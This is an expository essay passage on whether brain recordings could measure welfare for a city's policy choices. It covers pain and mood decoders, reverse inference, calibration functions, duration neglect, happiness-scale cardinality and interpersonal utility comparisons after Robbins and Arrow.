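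The decoders could tell a patient's worse times from her better ones fairly well. Given one recording from a high-pain moment and one from a low-pain moment, the best decoder for each patient would rank them correctly 67 to 85 percent of the time. Predictions of the exact pain score, from 0 to 10, were much less accurate. The models explained at most about 10 percent of the variation in those scores, and some did worse than guessing the patient's average every time. In one patient, predictions of a longer pain questionnaire were far better, so the 0 to 10 scale may be part of the problem.

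Shirvalkar and colleagues also applied painful heat to the same patients. Chronic pain depended mostly on the orbitofrontal cortex, while the brief heat pain seemed to depend more on the anterior cingulate. A decoder for chronic pain worked for heat pain in only one patient, so a city might need different decoders for different kinds of pain, even for the same person. Larger groups would make such findings more reliable. In *Characterization of spatiotemporal dynamics of binary and graded tonic pain in humans*, Caston, Smith and colleagues (2023) recorded from 20 patients during sustained heat.

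Researchers have also used brain recordings to predict mood. In 2018, Omid Sani and colleagues used implanted electrodes to predict changes in mood over several days in seven people with epilepsy. At a 2025 conference of the Social and Affective Neuroscience Society, researchers described recording sound, video and brain activity together to predict how people with treatment-resistant depression said they felt (SANS, 2025).

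Life satisfaction is harder to decode from brain activity. Green, van de Groep and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of well-being in young adults*, scanned 34 people aged 20 to 25 while they rated statements about five parts of their well-being. Statements about good family relationships produced more activity in the precuneus, towards the back of the brain, and statements about dealing with stress produced more in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Statements about self-confidence, having a purpose and feeling loved produced no distinct patterns. This gives some reason to doubt that life satisfaction is a single signal. But people have to think about their families to rate a statement about them, even if their home lives are miserable, so the activity may not show how satisfied they are.

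fMRI can currently detect strong, brief pain in a healthy person very reliably, but it can barely track how good they feel from minute to minute. Two papers from 2025 do not change this, because they address other questions. Chowdhury, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Individual Pain Sensitivity Using a Novel Cortical Biomarker Signature*, predict how sensitive a person is to pain, not how they feel now. Luo, Lay and colleagues (2025), in *Human neural correlates of emotional well-being (EWB)*, combined MRI studies of emotional well-being and called their review preliminary.

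### Happiness and expectations

For *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (2014), Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues scanned the brains of 26 people as they chose between sure sums of money and gambles, and asked them every two or three rounds how happy they were at that moment. A simple equation explained 47 percent of the variation in the answers on average. The equation uses only the events of the game and no brain data, so this figure should not be mistaken for the accuracy of a brain decoder.

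Suppose a player takes a gamble with an average payoff of $EV$ and receives $R$. The difference $R - EV$ is the prediction error, which is positive when the result is better than expected. Leaving out earlier rounds, the gamble changes her happiness by

$$w_2\,EV + w_3\,(R - EV) = w_3 R - (w_3 - w_2)\,EV$$

The weights $w_2$ and $w_3$ come from the players' ratings. Both were positive on average, and $w_3$ was larger, so the right-hand side implies that the same two pounds make a player less happy if she was expecting more. The effect of each round also faded quickly. On average it shrank to 61 percent of its size with every later round, so a win five rounds ago had about 8 percent of the effect of a new one ($0.61^5 \approx 0.08$). Players earned £28.51 on average and were no happier at the end than at the beginning.

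The equation also worked for 18,420 people who played a version on their phones. A preregistered replication from 2021 mostly confirmed the original results, according to *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, later separated the size of a reward from its probability. Happiness followed surprises about the probability, which players needed to learn in order to choose well, but not surprises about the size.

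The brain results count against reading happiness from a reward signal. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives dopamine, rose with good events in the game and predicted the happiness ratings that came afterwards. But while people were considering how happy they were, their answers were related to activity in another region, the right anterior insula, and not to activity in the ventral striatum. A scan of the cleaner's ventral striatum might therefore show that the bus's arrival was good news without showing how she felt on the way home.

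### Liking and wanting

A deeper problem with reward signals is that the brain seems to handle pleasure and motivation separately. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, calls them "liking", the pleasure of having something, and "wanting", the pull towards it. They usually occur together, which is why researchers long took dopamine to be the brain's pleasure chemical. Animals work hard for things that release it, and rats that lose it stop eating.

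Berridge and his colleagues tested this idea by watching rats' faces. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. The researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. These rats would have starved if nobody had fed them, but when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats did. They seemed to still like food but no longer want it.

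Wanting can also increase without an increase in liking. Mice with unusually high dopamine levels ran faster towards a sweet reward but showed no extra signs of enjoying it. To increase those signs, researchers had to stimulate other chemical systems, for example by injecting opioids into a tiny area of the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. Signals of wanting and liking can therefore come from places so close together that they would be hard to separate on an ordinary fMRI scan.

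In a 2013 experiment, Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that the appearance of a certain lever meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats hated the water and kept away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that created a strong need for salt, which the rats had never felt before. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed up to it and nibbled it. They wanted the salty water before they had tasted it in their new state, even though it had always disgusted them.

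Critics can reply that lip-licking is only a reaction and may not show what a rat feels. Berridge accepts this distinction and puts "liking" in quotation marks when he means the reaction rather than conscious pleasure. Laura Ferreri and colleagues reported in 2019 that people enjoyed music more after taking a drug that raises dopamine and less after taking one that blocks it. Dopamine may therefore contribute to some human pleasures even if rats can enjoy sugar without it.

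This matters to the city even if wanting and liking differ only in some cases. Suppose a resident who gambles on his phone has a surge of activity in his ventral striatum whenever he opens the app. The surge might reflect pleasure, but many people with addictions say they crave the thing more and enjoy it less over time. If the surge reflects wanting, it is closer to decision utility than to experienced utility, and the city would be back to measuring something like choice, which brain scans were meant to improve on.

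### Reasoning backwards from activity to feeling

An experimenter who applies heat knows what caused the brain activity that follows, but a city with only a scan has to infer a mental state from the activity. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference, and Russell Poldrack warned in 2006 that it is weak whenever many different states produce the same activity. Most of the brain activity seen during pain, for example, is not specific to pain. According to *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, painless touches and sounds that grab attention as strongly as a painful stimulus produce very similar EEG and fMRI responses.

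Bayes' theorem shows how much a high reading should change the city's mind. Take the 73 percent sensitivity and 92 percent specificity of the pain signature across the 18 studies, and suppose that 5 percent of residents are in pain when the city scans them. The probability that a resident with a high reading is in pain is

$$P(\text{pain} \mid \text{high}) = \frac{0.73 \times 0.05}{0.73 \times 0.05 + 0.08 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32$$

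Out of 10,000 residents, 500 would be in pain, and 365 of them would have high readings. Another 760 high readings would come from the 9,500 residents who were not in pain, so about two thirds of all high readings would be false alarms. On a hospital ward where half the patients are in pain, 90 percent of high readings would be correct. The difference comes from the share of people in pain, since the decoder is equally accurate in both places.

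Decoders that use patterns across many voxels are better than relying on one active region, because researchers can test them against specific alternatives. The pain signature passed such tests against warmth and pictures of ex-partners, but researchers know its specificity only for the alternatives they have tried. In daily life, a resident may also be itchy, hungry, startled by a horn or late for work. If the cleaner's reading is better in March, she may be happier, or she may have slept well and be more alert.

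People born without the ability to feel pain offer an unusually direct test of pain decoders, because they can say that a stimulus does not hurt. *Defining the Functional Role of NaV1.7 in Human Nociception* describes an earlier study that found no difference between their brain responses and other people's to normally painful stimuli. If that were right, much of the brain activity attributed to pain would occur without pain. However, critics have questioned how the study made the comparison, and the newer paper reports reduced responses when researchers put capsaicin cream on the skin of one such patient. The newer result is more encouraging for pain decoders, though one patient is too few to settle the question.

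### Learning from self-reports

Brain measurements were attractive to the city because they seemed not to depend on how people answer questions. But every decoder described here learned what activity means from people's answers. Write $y$ for a person's rating, $h$ for how good she really feels, $b$ for any systematic bias in her answers, and $e$ for random error:

$$y = h + b + e$$

If the random errors are unrelated to brain activity, they average out over many ratings. The best decoder trained on $y$ will then predict $h + b$ as accurately as brain activity allows. Suppose that people who feel like a 3 regularly say 5 because they do not want to complain. The decoder will learn to predict a 5 from the brain activity of someone who feels like a 3, and it will repeat this error on every future scan, including scans of people who never gave a rating.

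This is hard to notice because researchers usually measure a decoder's accuracy by comparing its output with self-reports. If a decoder somehow corrected for such a person's politeness and gave her a 3, they would record an error of two points. A decoder that was more accurate than self-reports would therefore score worse than one that reproduced them.

Defenders have a good answer about random error. A tired volunteer may press the wrong button or forget how she used the scale a minute ago, and a model that has learned from thousands of ratings can smooth out such slips. Noise in the ratings also makes decoders look worse than they are. In the simplest case,

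$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\rho}$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation between the readings and real feelings, and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects those feelings. If $\rho$ is 0.8, even a perfect decoder would reach a correlation of only about 0.89.

Noise in the ratings alone cannot explain the valence model's weak correlation in the chocolate and capsaicin experiment, though. If the model's true correlation with feelings were 0.5, $\rho$ would have to be $(0.10/0.5)^2 = 0.04$ to bring the observed figure down to 0.10, which means that 96 percent of the variation in the ratings would be noise. That much noise is hard to believe, because the average ratings rose and fell as the chocolate and the capsaicin arrived. Most of the weakness must come from the scans or the model.

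Checking for systematic bias requires outside evidence. The hidden infusion of remifentanil provides some, because it changed the readings independently of what the volunteers believed. Defenders can also take some hope from the history of thermometers. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with sensations of hot and cold, but later trusted them enough to correct those sensations, because different thermometers agreed with one another and fitted a growing body of physics. People could come to trust a decoder of hedonic tone in a similar way if its readings agreed with drug effects, behaviour, facial expressions and choices, even where these disagreed with what people said.

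At present, the different signs of pain do not agree very well. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* reports that existing pain decoders could not predict how much volunteers grimaced during painful heat. The researchers then trained a new decoder to predict the grimaces, and it had little or no overlap with the decoders for pain ratings, heat or unpleasantness. Faces and ratings may each express a different part of pain. If so, the city could not use one to correct the other.

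This result matters most for people who cannot speak or rate their pain, such as babies, people with advanced dementia and some patients with brain injuries. The case for brain measurement is strongest for them. Carers often have to judge their pain from their faces, and Wager and colleagues hoped that brain signatures might one day confirm it. Even a decoder with all the biases of self-report could help these patients.

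The decoder was trained on people who can speak, and the brains of people who cannot may be different. Sezgi Goksan and colleagues found in 2015 that a mild pinprick to the foot activated 18 of the 20 brain regions in newborn babies that it activated in adults. This is reassuring, but the two exceptions, the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, have both contributed to decoders of how pleasant or painful an experience is. In a patient with a brain injury, the damage that took away speech may also have changed the activity the decoder relies on. Wager and colleagues warned that a signature like theirs could not rule out pain in someone whose brain processes it in an unusual way.

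A high reading could still justify giving pain relief to a patient who cannot ask for it, especially when the treatment is safe. A low reading would be a poor reason to withhold relief, because on the ward where half the patients are in pain, about 23 percent of those with low readings would be in pain even if the decoder worked as well for these patients as it does for healthy volunteers.

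## Turning a brain signal into an amount of welfare

Suppose the city's decoder ranks the cleaner's moments perfectly, always giving a higher reading to moments when she feels better. The third premise also requires the city to know how much better one moment is than another, because it wants to add moments together. For that, it needs her calibration function, the rule that converts her readings into amounts of welfare.

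Take two timetables for the night bus and two equally long parts of her evening, the journey and the hour after it. Timetable X gives her readings of 5 and 5. Timetable Y packs her into a crowded express that gets her home early, with readings of 1 and 8. The better timetable depends on the calibration function $f$:

| Calibration function | Total for X (5 and 5) | Total for Y (1 and 8) | Better timetable |
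|---|---|---|---|
| $f(r) = r$ | 10 | 9 | X |
| $f(r) = r^2$ | 50 | 65 | Y |
| $f(r) = \sqrt{r}$ | 4.5 | 3.8 | X |

All three functions keep her moments in the same order, so a decoder that only ranks moments cannot show which is correct.

We can make some choices without a calibration function. A timetable with readings of 6 and 5 is better than X under any function that rises with the reading, because it is better in one hour and no worse in the other. X and Y are harder to compare because Y has both the worst hour and the best one. Many real policies are hard to compare for the same reason: they make some parts of a person's week better and others worse.

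### Adding up moments

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, worked out the conditions under which it makes sense to add up momentary feelings. They call the hedonic tone of a moment "instant utility", and assume that an observer can rank moments by it and recognise a neutral one. They also assume that the scale keeps the same meaning throughout, but admit that this probably fails across very different situations, such as a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult.

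They then impose three conditions on the total utility of an episode. Adding a stretch of neutral feeling leaves the total unchanged. Raising instant utility at any moment never lowers the total. Finally, swapping one part of an episode for a part with a higher total raises the total of the whole, whatever comes before or after. They proved that these conditions hold if and only if totals rank episodes in the same order as

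$$U = \int v(u(t))\,dt$$

where $u(t)$ is instant utility at time $t$, and $v$ is a function that never falls as $u$ rises and equals zero at the neutral point. If the decoder's reading takes the place of $u$, then $v$ is the calibration function.

The theorem guarantees that $v$ exists but does not give its shape. To make $v$ a straight line, and so get the plain area under Edgeworth's curve, Kahneman and colleagues need the further condition that the better of two episodes stays better when both improve by the same number of points for the same length of time. Squaring the readings violates this condition, because a rise from 5 to 6 then adds 11 units, while a rise from 8 to 9 adds 17.

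The integral suggests a way to find $v$, because time already has a cardinal scale. Suppose the cleaner judges that 40 minutes of a mild ache, with a reading of −2, are exactly as bad as 10 minutes of a worse one, with a reading of −6. Then $40\,v(-2) = 10\,v(-6)$, so the worse ache is four times as bad per minute, although its reading is only three times as far from zero. Enough judgments of this kind would trace out the whole function, but people would have to take proper account of how long each experience lasts, and they often don't.

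### Duration neglect and the shape of a life

In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 volunteers put a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30 while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still painful but usually less so. The long trial therefore contained all the pain of the short one, plus more. When the volunteers had to choose one to repeat, 69 percent chose the long trial.

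Patients who had a colonoscopy judged it in a similar way. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average and varied a lot in length, but length had a correlation of only 0.03 with patients' later ratings. The average of the pain at the worst moment and in the last moments predicted the ratings much better, with a correlation of 0.67. Psychologists call this disregard for length "duration neglect."

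Kahneman and colleagues treat duration neglect as a flaw of memory. They have good evidence, which counts against the objection that a government shouldn't add up the minutes of pain because people don't care how long it lasts. The volunteers pulled their hands out of the water as soon as they were allowed to. In unpublished experiments, people who compared hypothetical records of a long and a short trial side by side almost always chose the short one. So people do care about duration when they can see it, and their choices from memory are a poor guide to what they lived through.

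Duration neglect is still a serious problem for calibration. If the cleaner judges the two aches from memory, her answer will mostly reflect how bad each was at its worst and at its end, so it will not reveal $v$. If she compares two graphs instead, she will see how long each ache lasted, but she may not remember what a −6 feels like.

Another objection is that the integral ignores the order of good and bad periods in a life. It depends only on how much time the person spends at each level of welfare, so the same life run backwards would have the same total. The philosopher David Velleman argued in 1991 that order matters. Of two lives with the same total of momentary welfare, most people would prefer the one that starts badly and improves to the one that starts well and declines.

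Kahneman and colleagues answer part of this. They accept that the value of an activity depends on what came before it. An afternoon with a book is more welcome after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a computer. But instant utility, if measured properly, already includes this effect, because the reader feels better at the time. Similarly, a person whose life is improving may enjoy looking forward, and one in decline may feel regret, and both feelings show up in the readings. The answer doesn't cover two lives that match even in these feelings and differ only in the order of their moments. A hedonist will say that such lives are equally good, while Velleman would say that adding up moments misses something about the story they form.

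No brain scan can show whether the order of a person's good and bad years affects their overall welfare. The answer hardly matters for a bus timetable, but it would matter for a policy that makes childhood better and old age worse.

### The zero point

Kahneman and colleagues need a neutral point to compare episodes of different lengths. They think people recognise neutral experiences easily, and they liken these experiences to water that feels neither hot nor cold. Someone who puts one hand in each of two pails of warm water, one warmer than the other, will eventually report that both feel the same, neither hot nor cold. In their view, the neutral feeling stays the same even though the temperature that produces it has changed.

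The zero point doesn't matter when the city compares two policies for the same people over the same period. Moving zero up by two points subtracts two points from every moment under both policies, so the difference between them stays the same. But the zero point can determine which policy scores higher when the number of people who will live depends on the policy.

Suppose one family policy would lead to the birth of 1,000 children whose welfare averages 6 over their lives, and another to the birth of 1,500 whose welfare averages 4.5. Assume that the lives are equally long, that nobody else is affected, and that the city counts the welfare of people its policies bring into existence. If $n$ is the number of children, $w$ their average score and $z$ the score of a neutral life, the total is proportional to

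$$n\,(w - z)$$

The larger group has the higher total when $z = 0$ (6,750 against 6,000), but the smaller group does when $z = 2$ (4,000 against 3,750). The ranking switches at $z = 1.5$. If $z$ were 5, the lives in the larger group would be worse than neutral, and on this arithmetic it would be better if nobody lived them. The zero point also affects decisions about saving lives, because an extra year adds welfare only if the person would spend it, on balance, above that point.

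Brain recordings don't come with a neutral point. A decoder trained on ratings from "very unpleasant" to "very pleasant" uses whatever zero the volunteers used. The evidence from surveys is not much better. Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues, who ran a pilot survey with 128 people, called the evidence "critically scarce" on the neutral point, on whether steps along a happiness scale are equal, and on whether different people use the scale the same way.

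### The units of an fMRI signal

If the decoder uses fMRI, a further, physical problem is that the signal has no absolute unit. When neurons in a region become more active, the blood vessels nearby widen and deliver more oxygen than the neurons use. Oxygen-rich blood disturbs the scanner's magnetic field less, so the signal rises. The raw number depends on the scanner, its settings and the position of the head, so researchers usually report a percentage change from a baseline, such as a period in which the volunteer looks at a cross on a screen.

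Subtracting the baseline works well for a ten-second burst of heat, because the baseline just before it was painless, but badly for lasting moods. If the cleaner is miserable for the whole scan, she is miserable during the baseline too, and subtracting it removes much of what the city wanted to measure. The problem is worse when the city compares the January scan with the March one, because each has its own baseline.

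The signal also depends on her blood vessels. Caffeine narrows the vessels in the brain and can change the size of the response to the same stimulus. Ageing and disease can also change it. If she drinks coffee before the March scan but not the January one, her reading may change for a reason unrelated to the bus.

Researchers can partly correct brain scans for how strongly a person's blood vessels respond. They can ask the person to breathe air with extra carbon dioxide, which widens the vessels without much change in neural activity, and use the result to adjust the readings. Another scanning method, arterial spin labelling, magnetically tags the water in arterial blood and measures blood flow in millilitres per minute for each 100 grams of tissue. These methods would make readings more comparable across days, but researchers still couldn't convert them into amounts of welfare, because nobody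 knows how much better a person feels for each extra millilitre.

### Neurons that rescale

Implanted electrodes avoid the problem with blood vessels, and a neuron's firing rate has a well-defined unit, spikes per second. But the same firing rate can stand for different amounts of welfare.

In 2009 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa reported recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys as they chose between different amounts of juice. Many neurons fired faster when the juice was more valuable to the monkey, and they did so roughly in a straight line. The slope of the line depended on the range of values on offer. When the range was wide, each extra unit of value added fewer spikes. In the simplest version of this, known as range adaptation, the firing rate for value $V$ is

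$$F = F_{\min} + (F_{\max} - F_{\min})\,\frac{V - V_{\min}}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}$$

where $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values on offer. Suppose a neuron fires between 5 and 25 times per second. If the offers run from 0 to 2 drops of juice, a rate of 15 stands for 1 drop. If they run from 0 to 10 drops, the same rate stands for 5.

Kenway Louie and Paul Glimcher found a related effect in the parietal cortex of monkeys. Neurons there responded less to one option when the alternatives were more valuable. The two researchers describe this with a formula in which the brain divides the value of an option by the value of everything on offer. A simple form is

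$$R_i = R_{\max}\,\frac{V_i}{\sigma + \sum_j V_j}$$

where $R_i$ is the response to option $i$ and $\sigma$ is a constant. With $\sigma = 2$, an option worth 4 produces two thirds of the maximum response when it is the only one, but only 40 percent when there is another option worth 4 beside it.

Rescaling probably helps an animal choose. A neuron has a limited firing rate, and spreading its whole range over the available options makes small differences between them easier to detect. But rescaling would make it hard for a city to track a resident's welfare over years. If the night bus improves everything in the cleaner's week, from her journey to her sleep, her value neurons could adjust to the better range and fire as they did before, and a decoder using them would show no improvement.

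It might be right. People get used to good things, and perhaps she feels no better than she did in January. But she may feel much better, and her neurons may have rescaled their firing to a new range of values. The firing rates would be the same in both cases. The city could undo the rescaling if it knew $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$ in units of welfare, but those are among the amounts it is trying to measure.

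This objection has limits. If the adaptation is incomplete, some information about absolute value survives, and Katherine Conen and Padoa-Schioppa reported in 2019 that orbitofrontal neurons adapt only partially. Both groups also studied choices, so their results are about decision utility, and the neurons that produce pleasure or pain may behave differently. Researchers would need to check whether they do, especially for decoders that rely on the orbitofrontal cortex.

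### Two ways of asking about happiness

Decoders learn from ratings, so the shape of the calibration function also depends on how researchers ask for those ratings. In *Overstatement in happiness reporting with ordinal, bounded scale*, Tanaka, Yamada and colleagues (2016) scanned 30 people with fMRI while showing them sums of money between 0 and 10,000 yen. The volunteers said aloud how happy each sum made them, using a scale from 1 to 9 in some trials and any whole number from 0 upwards in others. Tanaka and colleagues call the first scale ordinal and the second cardinal, although the main difference is that only the first has an upper limit. As a control, the volunteers also judged how much of a black-and-white mosaic was white, using both scales.

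To compare the answers, the researchers removed extreme values and rescaled each set of numbers to run from 1 to 9. Happiness then rose in a straight line with money when measured with open-ended numbers. On the limited scale, it rose steeply at first and then flattened out, and over much of the range the answers were higher than the open-ended ones for the same sum. Answers on the limited scale were also higher for the mosaics, so the effect is not specific to happiness.

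Tanaka and colleagues conclude that people overstate their happiness on limited scales, but this depends on which scale one takes as the standard. When both sets of answers run from 1 to 9, a curve that flattens out lies above a straight line between the same two ends, so the higher ratings partly reflect the shape of the curve. The open-ended answers could equally be understatements. The experiment does show that the same person can rate the same sums along two differently shaped functions, depending on the question. Decoders trained on the two sets of answers would therefore give different estimates of how much happiness an extra 1,000 yen adds.

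The scans did not show which set was more accurate. The striatum was more active when people prepared an answer on the limited scale than on the open-ended one, and this difference was larger for happiness than for mosaics. The researchers suggest that the limited scale may have made people happier with the money or made them compare their answer more with earlier ones. The parietal cortex was also more active with the limited scale, but the screen showed the digits 1 to 9 in those trials, which may fully explain the difference.

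### Can survey answers be treated as amounts?

Economists have argued for decades about the same problem in happiness surveys. These surveys ask people to choose between ordered answers, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy", and researchers compare averages as if the steps were equal. Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that such data almost never show which of two groups is happier on average. They examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and reversed the standard results in all of them by rescaling the answers in ways they consider plausible.

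Their method resembles squaring the readings for the two timetables. A common statistical model assumes that the happiness behind people's answers follows a bell curve. If $X$ has a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $e^X$ is

$$e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$$

Suppose the cleaner's daily score, X, has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 under one timetable, and a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5 under another. The first is better on average. But if her true happiness is $e^X$, the averages become about 4.5 and 6.9, and the second is better. The transformation keeps every day in the same order but stretches the top of the scale, which favours the timetable with more very good days. When the option with the higher mean also varies more, stretching the bottom of the scale can reverse the ranking. The ranking is certain to survive every order-preserving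 transformation only if the two standard deviations are equal.

Plant (2024), in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, replies that Bond and Lang show what would follow if people used happiness scales in a strongly curved way, but give no evidence that they do. He also argues that we should expect people to treat the steps on a scale as equal. Survey respondents want researchers to understand them but can't explain how they are using the scale, so it makes sense for them to use it as others most likely would. Equal steps are the likely choice because people know them from rulers and kitchen scales.

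His evidence is suggestive. When Andrew Oswald asked people to mark their own height on a line from "very short" to "very tall", the marks rose almost linearly with their measured height. Alan Krueger and David Schkade asked people about their feelings twice, a week apart, and found that the answers varied by about the same amount at every level. If one point near the top stood for much more happiness than one point near the bottom, answers near the top should have varied less. But the first result is about height, which people can measure, and the second assumes that happy and unhappy people's real feelings vary equally from week to week.

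Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested how well the scales predict what people do next. Using annual surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Britain, Germany and Australia, they compared satisfaction with a home, partner, job or health in one year with moving, separating, changing jobs or going to hospital in the next. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted the event better than a set of economic and social facts. The chance of leaving fell almost in a straight line as satisfaction rose, even when they looked only at changes within the same person.

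This is strong evidence that the numbers mean something, and weaker evidence that the steps are equal. If real satisfaction is $f(r)$ for a score of $r$, and the chance of leaving is $q$ of that, the researchers observe

$$p = q(f(r))$$

A straight line appears if $f$ and $q$ are both straight, or if both bend and the bends cancel out. For example, real satisfaction might rise with the square of the score while the chance of leaving falls with the square root of satisfaction. Two straight lines are the simpler explanation. Finding nearly the same pattern in several areas of life also makes exact cancellation less likely, though still possible.

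Bond and Lang's critics have the better case about the direction of many effects. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) examined answers to an American survey from 2008 to 2017, in which people rated their lives from 0 to 10. No transformation that preserves the order of the answers could reverse the direction of the link with income. The links with education and household size could reverse, but only if people used the scale in a far more curved way than the evidence suggests. That is reassuring for a researcher who asks whether richer people rate their lives more highly. But the city also needs to know the sizes of effects, because it has to weigh a gain in one place against a loss in another, and a transformation can change those sizes a great deal without reversing the direction of any effect.

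The numbers must also keep their meaning over time. If the cleaner rates her mood at 6 both before the bus arrives and two years later, she may have got used to it, or she may feel better and have raised her standard for a 6. Plant calls the second possibility rescaling and thinks there is little of it. It is the survey version of the problem with the neurons. Caspar Kaiser analysed data on about 75,000 people, of whom some 6,000 said life had improved or worsened since the previous year although their scores had moved the other way. Even when he treated all these contradictions as rescaling, none of the main results changed direction.

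### Whether brain data could settle the dispute

A scanner could not show whether the step from 7 to 8 on a happiness scale is as large as the step from 3 to 4, because brain measures of happiness depend on self-reports. As Kaiser and Oswald point out, researchers who locate happiness in the brain first have to assume that people's happiness scores are meaningful. If a brain signal rose in a straight line with the scores, both might rise in proportion to happiness, or both might depart from proportion in the same way. If the signal and the scores disagreed, the scan would not show which of them was out of proportion to happiness.

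Early thermometers had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree at two fixed points can differ slightly in between, and comparing them does not show which liquid expands evenly. Physicists settled such questions with a theory of heat, but no comparable theory connects amounts of pleasure to amounts of brain activity.

Brain data could still make some calibration functions less plausible than others. Researchers could ask volunteers to trade intensity against duration with the graphs in front of them, fit $v$ to the answers, and test whether the same function of the brain reading works for heat, pressure and noise. Agreement between several imperfect methods would be useful, but the trade-offs are choices, so a critic could say they measure decision utility. Scans might also help when a score returns to its old level after a change in someone's life. If independent signs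 of pleasure had returned too, real adaptation would be a more likely explanation than a change in how the person uses the scale, as long as those signs had not also rescaled.

The required precision depends on the decision. If the calibration function has the form $f(r) = r^a$, timetable X is better for the cleaner when $a$ is below about 1.35, and Y is better when $a$ is above that. None of these methods can yet measure her exponent precisely enough to determine which timetable is better for her.

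## Why comparing one person's welfare with another's is hard

Suppose the city has one dose of a medicine that would raise either Ana's reading from 4 to 6 or Ben's from 10 to 13, and that researchers have made each person's scale cardinal but calibrated the two separately. Ben gains more if one point stands for the same amount of welfare in both of them. But if each of Ben's points stands for half as much welfare as one of Ana's, his 3-point gain equals only 1.5 of her points, which is less than her gain of 2.

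Write $k$ for the value of one of Ben's points, measured in Ana's points. Ben gains more when

$$3k > 2, \quad\text{that is, when } k > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

For people, the fourth premise is that $k$ has a value and that the city can find out enough about it.

Ana's and Ben's choices do not reveal $k$. Each of them would take the medicine whatever its value. Choices between gambles reveal more, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s. Say Ben is indifferent between staying at 10 and a coin toss that would put him at 13 or at 7. If he chooses so as to get the most welfare on average, the step up must be as large for him as the step down. Enough choices like this give him a complete cardinal scale. But if $u$ describes his choices, so does

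$$u' = a\,u + b \qquad (a > 0)$$

If we halve all his numbers, the coin toss gives him either 6.5 or 3.5 and the sure thing gives him 5, so he is still indifferent between them. If Ana gave him her dose, that might show that she is generous or that she believes he would gain more from it, but it wouldn't show that she is right.

Jevons wrote in 1871 that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, but that if it were more sensitive by the same ratio in every direction, nobody could ever discover the difference. Narens and Luce (1983) observe that economists who say utility cannot be compared between people usually argue from a similar principle.

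### Robbins and the limits of science

In *Significance of Economic Science* (1932), the British economist Lionel Robbins turned this doubt into a rule about what economists may present as science. He argued that economists who disagree about which of two goods a man prefers at certain prices can ask him or watch what he does. But if they disagree about whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than his neighbour gets from £2,000, asking will not help, because each man may claim to have more and neither can inspect the other's mind. Robbins thought a physical test would be no better, because testing the men's bloodstreams would test "blood, not satisfaction".

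Robbins was attacking a popular argument for redistribution, which held that an extra pound matters less to a person the more pounds she has, so moving money from rich to poor should raise total satisfaction. He replied that the premise compares successive pounds for one person, while the conclusion compares two people. To reach that conclusion, economists have to assume that people are equally capable of satisfaction, as Edgeworth did when he derived equal division. Robbins called this assumption a convention. If a visitor insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of a lower one, people could be indignant, but they could not prove him wrong. Robbins still favoured the convention of equality, because he believed that modern societies built on any other were unstable.

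Most economists came to agree with Robbins that no one can know another person's mind, according to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. *Values in Economic Science* dates the change to 1939 and the start of the New Welfare Economics, which eliminated comparisons of welfare between people. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a 1938 comment on a paper by Roy Harrod, Robbins (1997) called the practical implications of his disagreement with Harrod very slender. He had never objected to governments comparing people's welfare, as long as nobody called the comparison a scientific result.

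Robbins's remark about blood is weaker than it looks, because a test of blood or of the brain could measure satisfaction if scientists knew how the results related to it, though in 1932 they did not. Robbins also noted that societies make different assumptions about how much different people can feel. He took this as evidence that all such assumptions are conventional, but they could equally be factual claims, some of them false.

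### What a social rule has to compare

Doing without comparisons has a cost, which Kenneth Arrow made precise in 1951. Imagine three residents ranking three projects:

| Resident | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Bus | Barriers | Park |
| Ben | Barriers | Park | Bus |
| Chloe | Park | Bus | Barriers |

Two of the three prefer the bus to the barriers, two prefer the barriers to the park, and two prefer the park to the bus. Each project therefore loses a majority vote to one of the others, so majority voting cannot identify a best project.

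Arrow proved that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. No rule that turns individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent ranking for society can meet all four of his conditions. The rule must work whatever rankings people have. If everybody prefers one option to another, society must too. Society's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Finally, there must be no dictator, a person whose preferences always prevail.

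Sen showed that using the strength of each person's preferences as well as their order does not solve the city's problem if the strengths cannot be compared between people. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising solution is to allow richer information, including such comparisons. Arrow thought that comparisons of utility between people had no meaning. His restriction to rankings makes more sense for elections, where officials count votes without asking how much each voter cares, than for a city trying to find out which project does more good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* accordingly has separate sections on combining preferences and on combining welfare.

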